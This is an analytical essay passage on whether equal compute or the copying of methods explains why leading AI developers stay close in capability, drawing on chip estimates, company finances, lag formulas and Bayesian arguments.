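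Meta reportedly used several outside models to train a model code-named Avocado. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, names Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen. All three are open-weight models and weaker than the best closed ones, so Meta could learn from them without access to any rival's strongest system. In using Qwen, an American company was also learning from a Chinese one with far less compute, an example of the two-way copying that fails the symmetry test.

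Some analysts look for signs of distillation by comparing the words that different models overuse. This evidence suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models, but is unsure how much weight such evidence deserves. Similar wording could also come from web pages containing AI-written text, which any developer might collect without trying to copy a rival.

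The lags between OpenAI and Anthropic are so short that diffusion has trouble explaining them. Claude Fable 5 came out a month and a half after an OpenAI model first reached its level. If a training run takes three months, Anthropic could not have started copying when OpenAI's model came out and still finished in time. It could have learned the methods earlier from former OpenAI staff, or added them in a shorter round of post-training. But it is at least as likely that the two companies were developing similar methods at the same time, which would be easiest if they had similar amounts of compute for experiments.

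## How equal the five developers' compute is, and what keeps it so

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.74 million H100 chips. Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million, and xAI (now SpaceXAI) had roughly a third as much as OpenAI. These median estimates, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), cover the chips each developer uses for research, training and inference, whoever owns them. The 2024 figures in the table come from the accompanying methodology, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

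| Developer | December 2024, million H100e (90% interval) | December 2025, million H100e (90% interval) | OpenAI's compute divided by the developer's, 2024 | The same, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 (0.28–0.49) | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 (0.21–0.78) | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 (0.15–0.30) | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 (0.12–0.48) | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 1.6 | 1.8 |
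| SpaceXAI | 0.20 (0.17–0.24) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 1.9 | 2.8 |

Epoch AI's 2023 estimates cover only OpenAI, at 103,000 H100 equivalents, so the comparison starts in 2024. That year, the developer with the most compute had 2.1 times as much as the one with the least, and in 2025 it had 2.8 times as much. The whole increase is due to xAI, which tripled its compute in 2025 while the others multiplied theirs by 3.8 to 5.7. Among the other four, the ratio of most to least fell from 2.0 to 1.75.

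The formula for the gap between two developers measures compute in doublings. OpenAI had 0.1 doublings more compute than Google, 0.6 more than Anthropic, 0.8 more than Meta and 1.5 more than xAI. The parity explanation's premise that developers have similar compute therefore seems to hold well for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, passably for Meta and poorly for xAI. But SpaceXAI was also clearly last in capability in June 2026, so its shortage of compute is consistent with the view that compute determines capability. Google fits that view less well. It was six points behind OpenAI that June, and a tenth of a doubling could explain a gap of that size only if compute had an enormous effect.

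These estimates are uncertain. If their errors are independent, OpenAI had between 0.6 and 1.9 times DeepMind's compute, and between 2.1 and 3.8 times xAI's. So xAI had less compute than OpenAI, but DeepMind may well have had more.

### Where the estimates are weak

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts chips to H100e by their theoretical peak speed in 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as 2.3 H100s. Real workloads rarely reach peak speed, and the shortfall can differ between chips, so two fleets with the same H100e may not be equally useful.

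OpenAI's figure is among the better ones because the company disclosed its power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's chips match the mix Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded, then calculates how many that much power could run. The mix matters because a gigawatt of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips supplies about 1.8 times as much compute as a gigawatt of H100s. An H100 and its share of supporting equipment draw about 1,450 watts, while a GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but provides as much compute as 2.5 H100s. As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill and rental prices at the time, and got 1.64 million H100e.

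xAI's figure is the most certain. Nearly all its chips were in the two Colossus data centres in Memphis, and SpaceX has published details of both. The main doubt is whether another 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 had started work by the end of the year. Epoch AI's methodology page gives a slightly higher median for xAI, 635,000 H100e, which would lower the ratio to OpenAI from 2.8 to 2.7.

Epoch AI assumes that 69 per cent of the 5 million H100e Google owned were installed and running, and assigns 46 per cent of those to DeepMind, though that share could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, but that half includes chips that run DeepMind's Gemini models for companies as well as chips rented to outsiders. Meta owned 2.3 million H100e, and Epoch AI similarly assigns about half of the working chips to the company's AI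 laboratory. The rest run the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI calls the Meta split "pretty rough", and the DeepMind split is not much more certain.

The figure for Anthropic relies heavily on a competitor's number, since it starts from the 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's memo to investors. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. OpenAI had more reason to understate Anthropic's capacity than to overstate it. If OpenAI did understate it, the two companies were closer than the table shows.

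Evidence from data centres supports a figure above a million. At the end of 2025 Amazon had about 700,000 of its own Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at an Indiana campus it built for Anthropic. A Mississippi campus with another 200,000 H100e probably served Anthropic too. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and Google's TPUs elsewhere.

The gap looks larger when measured by spending. Anthropic reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2025, 42 per cent of OpenAI's $16.3 billion, although OpenAI put Anthropic's power capacity at about 75 per cent of its own. Epoch AI suggests several possible explanations: Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, it pays less for its chips, its chips do less per watt, or the two companies keep their accounts differently.

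Anthropic's accounts, published in October 2026 before it sold shares to the public, support the first reason. Inc. Russia, citing a draft that Reuters saw, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs for 2025 at $7.33 billion. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that $2.33 billion of that fell in the first half, leaving $5 billion for the second. OpenAI's bill grew 2.4-fold from 2024 to 2025. If it rose steadily at that rate during 2025, OpenAI spent about $9.9 billion in the second half, and Anthropic spent about half as much.

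Cheaper chips could explain the rest. Anthropic would need to pay about a quarter less per H100e than OpenAI to have 68 per cent of its compute for half the money. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that Epoch AI cites, estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44 per cent less to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of that saving Google and Amazon pass on to Anthropic.

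The size of the ratio between OpenAI and Anthropic therefore depends on the method, but it fell by either one. By annual cloud bills, it went from 2.7 in 2024 to 2.4 in 2025. By the calculation above, it was about 2.0 in the second half of 2025.

### Compute owned, used and left for research

The five developers own very unequal amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes 5 million H100e to Google, about a quarter of the world's total. Google owned twice as much as Meta and nine times as much as xAI had in Colossus, while OpenAI and Anthropic, the two strongest developers, owned almost none.

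Chip ownership is a poor guide to who can train the best model, because Anthropic trains Claude on chips it rents from Google. But ownership does show who could make the developers' compute less equal. Google had about 3.4 million H100e of its own chips running at the end of 2025, so it could in principle have given DeepMind twice OpenAI's compute. Contracts with cloud customers limited how much Google could take back, but DeepMind's rough equality with OpenAI was still partly Google's choice. Google's managers evidently thought some of those chips were worth more to cloud customers, search and advertising than to DeepMind. This is mild evidence that they did not expect twice the compute to decide the race.

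The compute ratio between OpenAI and Anthropic also depends on whether to count the chips that cloud companies use to sell the two developers' models. Epoch AI leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, because OpenAI neither pays for them nor controls them. It includes the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to sell Claude, because Anthropic pays for them. Counting the Microsoft chips that run OpenAI's models could add as much as 25 per cent to OpenAI's total, which would raise the ratio from 1.5 to 1.8. Leaving out the chips used to sell Claude, roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute, would instead raise it to 1.6.

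The compute left after serving customers probably matters most for building better models. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for inference and half for research and development, which includes training. Half of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e is about 870,000. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies on a press report that training cost $4.1 billion in 2025, or 60 per cent of the company's $6.8 billion cloud bill. That share of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e is about 720,000.

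Anthropic's filing suggests that the share of its compute going to research was rising. Tom's Hardware calculates that training, research and internal use took at least 52 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at least 66 per cent in the first half of 2026. At 66 per cent, Anthropic would have had about 790,000 H100e for these purposes at the end of 2025. OpenAI would then have had 1.1 to 1.2 times as much research compute as Anthropic, a lead of less than a third of a doubling.

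This estimate assumes that a dollar of research spending buys as many chips as a dollar spent on serving customers, and it is at least as uncertain as the 1.4 gigawatt figure. "Internal use" also includes Anthropic staff's ordinary office work with Claude. Even so, the result fits benn's argument that a popular product uses up chips the developer could have used for training. OpenAI had around a billion users to serve. Anthropic, by its own account, had more demand than it could meet, yet it kept most of its compute for other work.

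| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bill, 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Spending on research compute, 2025 | about $8 billion | $4.1 billion | 2.0 |
| Compute used, end of 2025 | 1.74 million H100e | 1.19 million H100e | 1.5 |
| Power capacity, end of 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW | 1.4 |
| Research compute, end of 2025 | about 0.87 million H100e | 0.72–0.79 million H100e | 1.1–1.2 |

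OpenAI and Anthropic are clearly at parity by the measure in the table's last row. By the measure in the first row, OpenAI had more than twice as much compute as Anthropic, which still kept up with it. Spending is probably more misleading than the chip estimates, because it averages over a year of very fast growth and the two companies pay different prices. Still, the choice of measure changes the answer more than most people arguing about parity acknowledge.

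The gap in spending has since shrunk. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that compute would cost the company $50 billion in 2026. If its spending grew steadily to reach that total, OpenAI spent about $14 billion in the third quarter, 1.4 times Anthropic's nearly $10 billion.

### Investors, clouds and chip makers

Developers can have similar amounts of compute without having similar sales, because investors also fund it. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, which didn't cover its $7.33 billion compute bill, let alone its other costs. Investors paid the difference. By autumn 2026 they had given Anthropic $141 billion, of which it still had $131 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as its test case and concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the first constraint on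 the leaders' compute growth.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI can draw on their parent companies instead. A developer in this group can therefore fall behind in sales for a year or two and still keep up in chips, as long as a wealthy backer expects it to recover.

The large cloud companies also supply compute to several developers, because they profit from more than one at once. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) describes how Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude to their own customers and compete with it. According to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026), Anthropic committed in April 2026 to spend more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, and Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option for up to $20 billion more.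 Amazon gets some of its investment back through Anthropic's payments for computing power.

OpenAI has also signed cloud agreements with Amazon and Google, and Meta has rented compute from Google. Google supplies three of DeepMind's four main rivals, and by October 2026 it was renting compute from the fourth. Google would keep those chips if it cared only about winning the race, but it seems to prefer the revenue from renting them out and, in Anthropic's case, a share in the company's success.

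Having several makers of AI chips also helps keep compute equal. OpenAI's fleet in 2025 was almost entirely Nvidia's. Anthropic uses Nvidia chips, Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and, from 2027, AMD chips, so no single supplier can cut off its access to chips. Non-Nvidia chips now ship in very large numbers. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which helps make TPUs, shipped about 800,000, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is more computing power than OpenAI's entire fleet had nine months earlier.

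Finally, a follower can take chips from users outside the race. The five developers' estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You put the world's working total at the end of 2025 at around 16 million, so other users had more than 60 per cent of it. A developer short of chips could outbid those users without taking any from its rivals. But this reserve is limited. Josh You calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadrupled theirs every year while the total tripled, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. Long before then, one leader's gains would start to come at another's expense.

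### SpaceX as a landlord

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. Google then agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs, probably also about 280,000 H100e, for $920 million a month from October. SpaceX leased both companies large parts of a fleet that xAI had built to beat them.

Renting evens out compute among the developers that want it most and can pay, but it can leave the owner's own laboratory further behind. If Colossus 1 is moved from xAI to Anthropic in the December 2025 estimates, the ratio of OpenAI's compute to Anthropic's falls from 1.5 to 1.2, but the ratio of OpenAI's to SpaceXAI's rises from 2.8 to 5.1. SpaceX limited this effect by building quickly. By mid-2026 it had about 1.4 million H100e, of which roughly 1.1 million were still available to SpaceXAI.

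The rentals have grown since. According to its filing, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, expected in December 2026. At the price Google pays, that would rent more than 900,000 H100e, although Anthropic may be paying more per chip.

Catching up this way is expensive. Google's rent works out at about $4.50 per H100e per hour, while Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid around $1.95 in 2024. Dwarkesh, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, calculates that Google's deal costs roughly twice the spot price, the going rate for chips without a long contract. He thinks developers accept such prices because spot chips come in small lots and aren't secure enough for a company's models and customer data. Comparing developers by spending therefore overstates how much compute a late renter has.

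The compute Anthropic rents from SpaceX is also less secure. Anthropic's main contracts with Google and Amazon run into the 2030s, but after early 2027 either side can end the SpaceX agreement on 90 days' notice, and SpaceX could then use the chips for its own models. At least this part of the current balance depends on SpaceX continuing to rent chips to a competitor.

### How success buys compute

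The source of the money for Anthropic's chips changed over two years. The table combines the filing with later reports. The figures for the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 come from subtraction.

| Period | Revenue | Compute spending | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion | 201% |
| Second half of 2025 | $3.4 billion | $5.0 billion | 145% |
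| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | nearly $10 billion | almost 60% |

Investors had to cover a large part of Anthropic's compute bill until the end of 2025. From early 2026 customers could cover all of it, mainly because business demand for Claude to write software had grown. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) dates the start of this growth to the release of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the first quarter of 2025.

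Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so supply lagged demand in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue more than doubled and compute spending rose by about two thirds. In the third quarter, compute spending grew by almost 80 per cent and revenue by 45 per cent, as new capacity arrived and Anthropic paid for short-term deals such as Colossus. Its minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose about fivefold, from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $266 billion six months later. Its annualised revenue also rose about fivefold over roughly the same period, from $9 billion to about $46 billion.

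In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, the ratio of OpenAI's spending to Anthropic's falls by a quarter each year. The simplest reading is that Anthropic made models people wanted while it had less compute than OpenAI, and used the proceeds to buy more. If so, good models came before equal compute, while the parity explanation requires the reverse.

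That reading isn't the only one, since Anthropic's early models also needed investors' chips, and its research compute may never have been far behind OpenAI's. But the reading shows how the parity explanation could have cause and effect backwards. Suppose the leaders stay close because they copy one another's methods, as the diffusion explanation holds. Their products would then sell about equally well, investors would see several plausible winners, and cloud companies would be happy to supply them all. The leaders would end up with similar compute because their models were similar. Equal compute is therefore much weaker evidence for the parity explanation than it first appears.

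### What a correlation between compute and capability can show

The five developers rank in nearly the same order by their compute in December 2025 as by their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months later. OpenAI is first on both lists, Meta fourth and SpaceXAI last, while Google and Anthropic swap second and third place. The rank correlation is 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match, and only 5 of the 120 possible orderings would match at least this well. This correlation alone does not show that compute decides the ranking.

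But the same pattern could appear even if compute had no effect on capability. If investors gave each developer chips in proportion to how good its last model was, and good developers tended to stay good, the developers with the most compute would still produce the best models.

Measuring compute before capability solves only part of the problem. Because Anthropic orders most of its chips more than a year ahead, the success of its June 2026 model cannot have paid for the compute it had in December 2025. But the staff and methods behind that model could already have impressed investors in 2024, helping Anthropic raise the money for those chips. Anthropic's skill would then have contributed to both its compute and its model's later score, and the correlation between the two would overstate the effect of compute.

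Other forces weaken the correlation between compute and capability. A rich parent company may buy chips because its models are bad. You describes Meta as spending heavily to catch up, and it gave its laboratory about four times as much compute by the end of 2025 as a year earlier. If struggling developers get more chips, compute and capability can look unrelated even when each chip helps. But a developer that falls behind can also lose compute to a stronger one, as SpaceXAI did when SpaceX leased out Colossus 1, and that strengthens the correlation.

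With only five developers, no statistical correction can separate these effects. It would help to find compute that a developer received for reasons unrelated to the quality of its models. Google's and Meta's compute comes closest, since advertising pays for their chips whether or not Gemini or Muse Spark does well. Even this compute depends partly on model quality, because Zuckerberg directed so much of Meta's money to the laboratory only after Llama 4 had fallen far behind.

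## How large a lead a compute advantage should produce

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic and 2.8 times as much as xAI. Whether it is surprising that rivals stay close depends on how large a lead these ratios should produce if compute determines who is ahead. Under mid-range assumptions, OpenAI should be about two months ahead of Anthropic and five months ahead of xAI.

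### From a ratio to a lag

Suppose two developers use the same methods, and the leader always has R times the follower's compute. Effective compute grows g-fold a year at both. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown R-fold. That takes t years, where g^t = R, so

lag in years = ln R / ln g

If compute grows fourfold a year and software progress makes each unit of it three times as effective, effective compute grows by a factor of g = 12 a year. That is 23 per cent a month, or a factor of 1.51 in two months, so a developer with two thirds of its rival's compute is two months behind. The table gives the lag for other ratios and other rates of software progress. A ratio of ten is roughly the leaders' advantage over some Chinese developers.

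| Software progress per year | g | Lag at a ratio of 1.5 | Lag at a ratio of 2.8 | Lag at a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x (none) | 4 | 3.5 months (4.1 points) | 8.9 months (10.4 points) | 19.9 months (23.3 points) |
| 3x | 12 | 2.0 months (2.3 points) | 5.0 months (5.8 points) | 11.1 months (13.0 points) |
| 6x | 24 | 1.5 months (1.8 points) | 3.9 months (4.5 points) | 8.7 months (10.1 points) |

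Software progress leaves R unchanged but shortens the lag, because the follower reaches any given level sooner.

The conversion to points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year. Dividing 14 by the number of times effective compute doubles in a year gives k, the value of one doubling in the earlier formula for the gap between rivals. This makes k 7.0 points without software progress, 3.9 with threefold progress a year and 3.1 with sixfold. The top row is the most favourable to compute because it attributes all of the frontier's gains to chips.

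*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, gives a more direct estimate of k, based on three generations of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained the four models in each generation in the same way with different amounts of compute, so differences within a generation should mostly reflect compute. The average gain is about 2.8 ECI points per doubling of compute, and the three generations range from 2.0 to 3.3. At 2.8 points, the three ratios in the table would produce lags of 1.4, 3.5 and 7.9 months, slightly less than those in the bottom row. Twelve Llama models are a small sample, and none of them is a reasoning model, so k could be quite different for the models that now lead.

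### How fast compute and software improve

Estimates of compute growth agree fairly well. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI puts growth in the largest training runs at four to five times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives about five. Assuming fivefold instead of fourfold annual growth shortens the lags in the middle row by less than a month, even at a compute ratio of ten.

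Software progress is much harder to measure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of roughly threefold to fourfold a year, including a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

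The sixfold rate comes from Ho and colleagues. They calculated how much the best models would have improved each year with constant training compute, then how much extra compute would have given the same improvement. Their central estimate was sixfold, but their range ran from 1 to 50, mostly because they were unsure how much compute helps. If doubling compute raises scores only a little, as it seems to for the Llama 3.1 models, software must have improved very quickly to explain the rise in scores. Eli compares several methods in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* and reaches a similar best guess of 6.3.

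Nobody seems to defend the top row as a central estimate. The nearest figure is from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which finds that algorithms improve about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the least training compute anyone has yet used to reach a given score. That measures how quickly the compute needed to reach an old level falls, which may be faster than progress at the frontier.

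The predicted lag varies much less than the estimates of software progress, because it depends on the logarithm of g. Raising software progress from 1.6-fold to 60-fold cuts the predicted lag between OpenAI and Anthropic from 2.6 months to 0.9. All of these estimates imply a close race between the two companies.

### Where the formula could go wrong

The formula uses the ratio of the compute that developers use to build models, which can differ from the ratio of their total compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had only an estimated 1.1 to 1.2 times as much research compute as Anthropic. Under the middle row's conditions, the formula predicts that Anthropic would lag by two to four weeks.

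The formula also treats the compute ratio as constant. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives growth rates of fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If compute follows spending, those rates would reduce a ratio of 1.5 in OpenAI's favor to 1 in 17 months.

Private methods would lengthen the lag. Suppose the follower gets each of the leader's methods d years late, and software improves s-fold a year. The leader's advantage in effective compute is then R × s^d, and

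lag in years = (ln R + d ln s) / ln g

With threefold software progress, a six-month delay adds 2.7 months to every lag in the middle row. Anthropic would be 4.6 months behind OpenAI instead of two, and more than half of that lag would come from secrecy rather than chips.

If the leader's methods never spread to other developers, its lead would keep growing. On Gan's assumption that four times the research compute doubles the speed of progress, a developer with 1.5 times the compute improves its methods 1.22 times as fast, which would add 1.2 months to its lead every year. With 2.8 times the compute, it would add 3.6 months a year. So a modest compute advantage can produce an ever-growing lead, but only if the leader keeps its discoveries secret for years.

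How quickly rivals can copy a company's software progress may depend on what that progress consists of. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of it may come from better training data rather than new algorithms. A departing employee can explain an idea to a new employer more easily than reproduce a large dataset, so rivals could take longer to match better data than to adopt new ideas.

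A method that everyone knows can still give a larger benefit to developers with more compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of language model. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They conclude that algorithmic progress has benefited developers with greater compute more than smaller ones.

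This effect should be small between developers with nearly equal compute. If a method's benefit doubled with every tenfold increase in compute, a developer with 1.5 times its rival's compute would gain 13 per cent more from the method, and its lead would grow from 2.0 months to about 2.5. With ten times its rival's compute, its lead would grow from 11 months to more than 14.

### How often the developer with less compute comes out ahead

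Models also differ in how efficiently they use compute. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles. If we assume that the logarithm of efficiency is normally distributed, its standard deviation is 0.63 powers of ten, because a factor of 41 is 1.61 powers of ten and the two percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart.

When two developers each release a model, both models vary in this way, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.63 × √2 = 0.89. The developer with more compute then has the better model with probability

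P = Φ(log₁₀ R / 0.89)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The last column repeats the calculation with half the standard deviation, which corresponds to a 6.4-fold spread.

| Compute ratio | Chance of the better model, 41-fold spread | Chance of the better model, 6.4-fold spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 65% |
| 2.8 | 69% | 84% |
| 10 | 87% | 99% |

The last column is probably more accurate for flagship models. The whole sample includes small and specialised models, and errors in the compute figures widen its spread. Companies also take more care with a flagship, and can delay or rename one that disappoints.

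The scatter at the frontier may be smaller still. The 13 reasoning models that set a new record on Epoch AI's index between September 2024 and June 2026 had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points around a straight line, whereas a standard deviation of 0.63 powers of ten would be about 8 points at k = 3.9. If every flagship varied as little as the record-setters, a developer with 1.5 times its rival's compute would have the better model about nine times in ten. But a model appears on the list of records only if it did well, so the list understates how much flagships vary. The probability for OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore be anywhere from slightly above 50 per cent to about 90 per cent.

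Release timing can change which of two companies leads, even without any luck. Between April and December 2025, OpenAI's major releases (o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2) came about four months apart. A follower that was always exactly two months behind would take first place only if it released a model more than two months after OpenAI's latest one, and would hold it until OpenAI's next release. With random timing, it would take the lead with half of its releases and keep it for a month on average. Google's two spells in first place in 2025 each lasted about three weeks, as one might expect from a company slightly behind OpenAI. A brief change of leader is therefore poor evidence against the view that compute decides who leads.

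Errors in the scores can change the order too. In Epoch AI's June 2026 scores, GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, but in the September edition Claude Fable 5 was ahead by 0.8 points.

### How much a close race should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule gives the effect of an observation on the probability of a hypothesis. If H is the view that compute decides, and the only alternative is that it is irrelevant above some minimum, then

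P(H | close) = P(H) × P(close | H) / [P(H) × P(close | H) + P(not H) × P(close | not H)]

Suppose someone starts out thinking the two views are equally likely, then learns that two rivals are within three months of each other. The probabilities in the next table are illustrative and assume that g is 12 and that efficiency has the 6.4-fold spread. If compute is irrelevant, only chance separates the rivals.

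| Compute ratio | Chance of a close race if compute decides | Chance if compute is irrelevant | Belief that compute decides, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 43% | 46% | 48% |
| 2.8 | 29% | 46% | 39% |
| 10 | 5% | 46% | 10% |

For the first row, the calculation is 0.5 × 0.43 / (0.5 × 0.43 + 0.5 × 0.46) ≈ 0.48. Learning that OpenAI and Anthropic are close should barely change anyone's mind, because a close race is almost equally likely under both views. If these were the only two explanations, a close race between developers with a tenfold difference in compute would be strong evidence against the view that compute decides. But some of the lost 40 percentage points should go to the diffusion explanation, since the follower might have trained on the leader's outputs.

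With the scatter reduced to 1.2 points, as among the record-setting models, belief falls to 44 per cent at a compute ratio of 1.5, which is little different from the result with the larger scatter. At a ratio of 2.8, it falls to 8 per cent, compared with 39 per cent with the larger scatter. How much evidence a pair like OpenAI and xAI provides therefore depends heavily on how much flagship models vary, which nobody has measured well.

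The leaders have been close for more than two years, which gives a sceptic about compute many observations to cite. Ten independent observations at a ratio of 1.5 would together reduce belief in the importance of compute from 50 to 33 per cent. Ten model releases are much weaker evidence than that, because successive models from the same companies share staff, data and methods.

Statisticians call the underlying problem restricted range. A driver who always sets out with between 38 and 42 litres of petrol will find that the amount has little to do with how far she gets before the tank is empty, because traffic, hills and weather vary more than the fuel does. She would be wrong to conclude that fuel doesn't matter, since with only four litres she would run out much sooner.

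The leading developers also differ little in compute. In the sample of Mertens and colleagues, models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th. If chance produced the 41-fold spread in efficiency and nothing else mattered, compute would explain about 69 per cent of the variation in effective compute across that range. Among the five developers, whose compute differs by at most 2.8 times, it would explain about 6 per cent, or 20 per cent with the smaller efficiency spread, although a doubling of compute has the same value in every case.

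Ho and colleagues found that the capability scores of the ten best models in late 2025, including models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another on their scale. By their central estimate, a 3.3-fold difference in training compute would produce a gap of that size. The scores are therefore about as close as one would expect if compute mattered as much as Ho and colleagues estimate, although choosing only the ten best models guarantees some closeness.

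### What a close race does count against

The cluster claim, that the company with the most compute wins and keeps its lead, is easier to challenge. With shared methods and twelvefold growth in effective compute a year, having twice a rival's compute gives a lead of 3.3 months, and having three times as much gives 5.3 months. Setting the lag to one year in the formula gives R = g, so a developer would need 12 times its rival's compute to stay a year ahead. Even without software progress, it would need four times as much, a larger advantage than any of the five developers had over another in 2025.

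At the end of 2024, OpenAI had about 1.8 times as much compute as Anthropic measured by chips, and about 2.7 times as much measured by annual cloud bills. If such an advantage produced a lasting lead, Anthropic should have fallen further behind, but by June 2026 it was probably no more than two or three months behind. If that outcome had a 10 per cent chance under the cluster claim and a 45 per cent chance under the other views, someone who began 50 per cent confident in the cluster claim should now be about 18 per cent confident. These probabilities are also illustrative.

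The same history is compatible with the returns claim, that more compute gives proportionally more capability. A compute ratio of 1.8 should produce a lag of 2.8 months, and the ratio had fallen to 1.5 by the end of 2025. The history fits less well with the version of the cluster claim in which revenue from the best model buys an ever larger share of chips, because the ratio should then have grown.

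### Whether leads will start to grow once AI does the research

Defenders of the cluster claim can reply that the race so far has not tested it, because small leads may begin to grow only when AI systems do much of the research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that algorithmic progress comes mostly from intellectual work, which AI may automate relatively early. If models did little of that work until recently, defenders would expect a close race from 2024 to 2026.

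To extend the lag formula to such an effect, suppose methods improve four times as fast once a developer's own models reach some threshold. Dean's supplement to *AI 2027* gives that multiplier for early 2027. A leader with 1.5 times its rival's compute crosses the threshold two months earlier. During those two months its effective compute grows 2.6-fold, so when the follower reaches the threshold, the leader has 2.6 times the follower's effective compute, up from 1.5 times. At k = 3.9, the capability gap grows from 2.3 points to 5.3.

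But then the follower speeds up too, and goes through the same stages as the leader, still two months later. This kind of compounding makes each month of lead more valuable but doesn't lengthen the lead. That might be enough to decide the outcome if being first by a small margin brings a great deal of power. For the lag to grow, the leader needs an advantage that remains after the follower crosses the threshold, such as more chips to run its AI researchers or discoveries that it keeps private.

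Compute may also limit the speed-up. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed past algorithmic advances, ran some small tests, and found that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. AI researchers with plenty of ideas could therefore still have to wait for chips to test them. This makes runaway growth from software alone less likely, but if research did speed up, the need for compute would favour the developer with more chips.

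Faster progress has not lengthened leads so far. After the frontier sped up in 2024, rivals still caught each new leader within months. But that speed-up reached the whole field, whereas one caused by AI researchers could start inside a single company and stay there for a while.

Given this reply, the record from 2024 to 2026 doesn't count against the cluster claim, but it can't support the claim either. Unless the claim's defenders say in advance how much of the research AI systems must do before leads begin to grow, they can explain away a close race of any length.

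## What happened where compute was unequal

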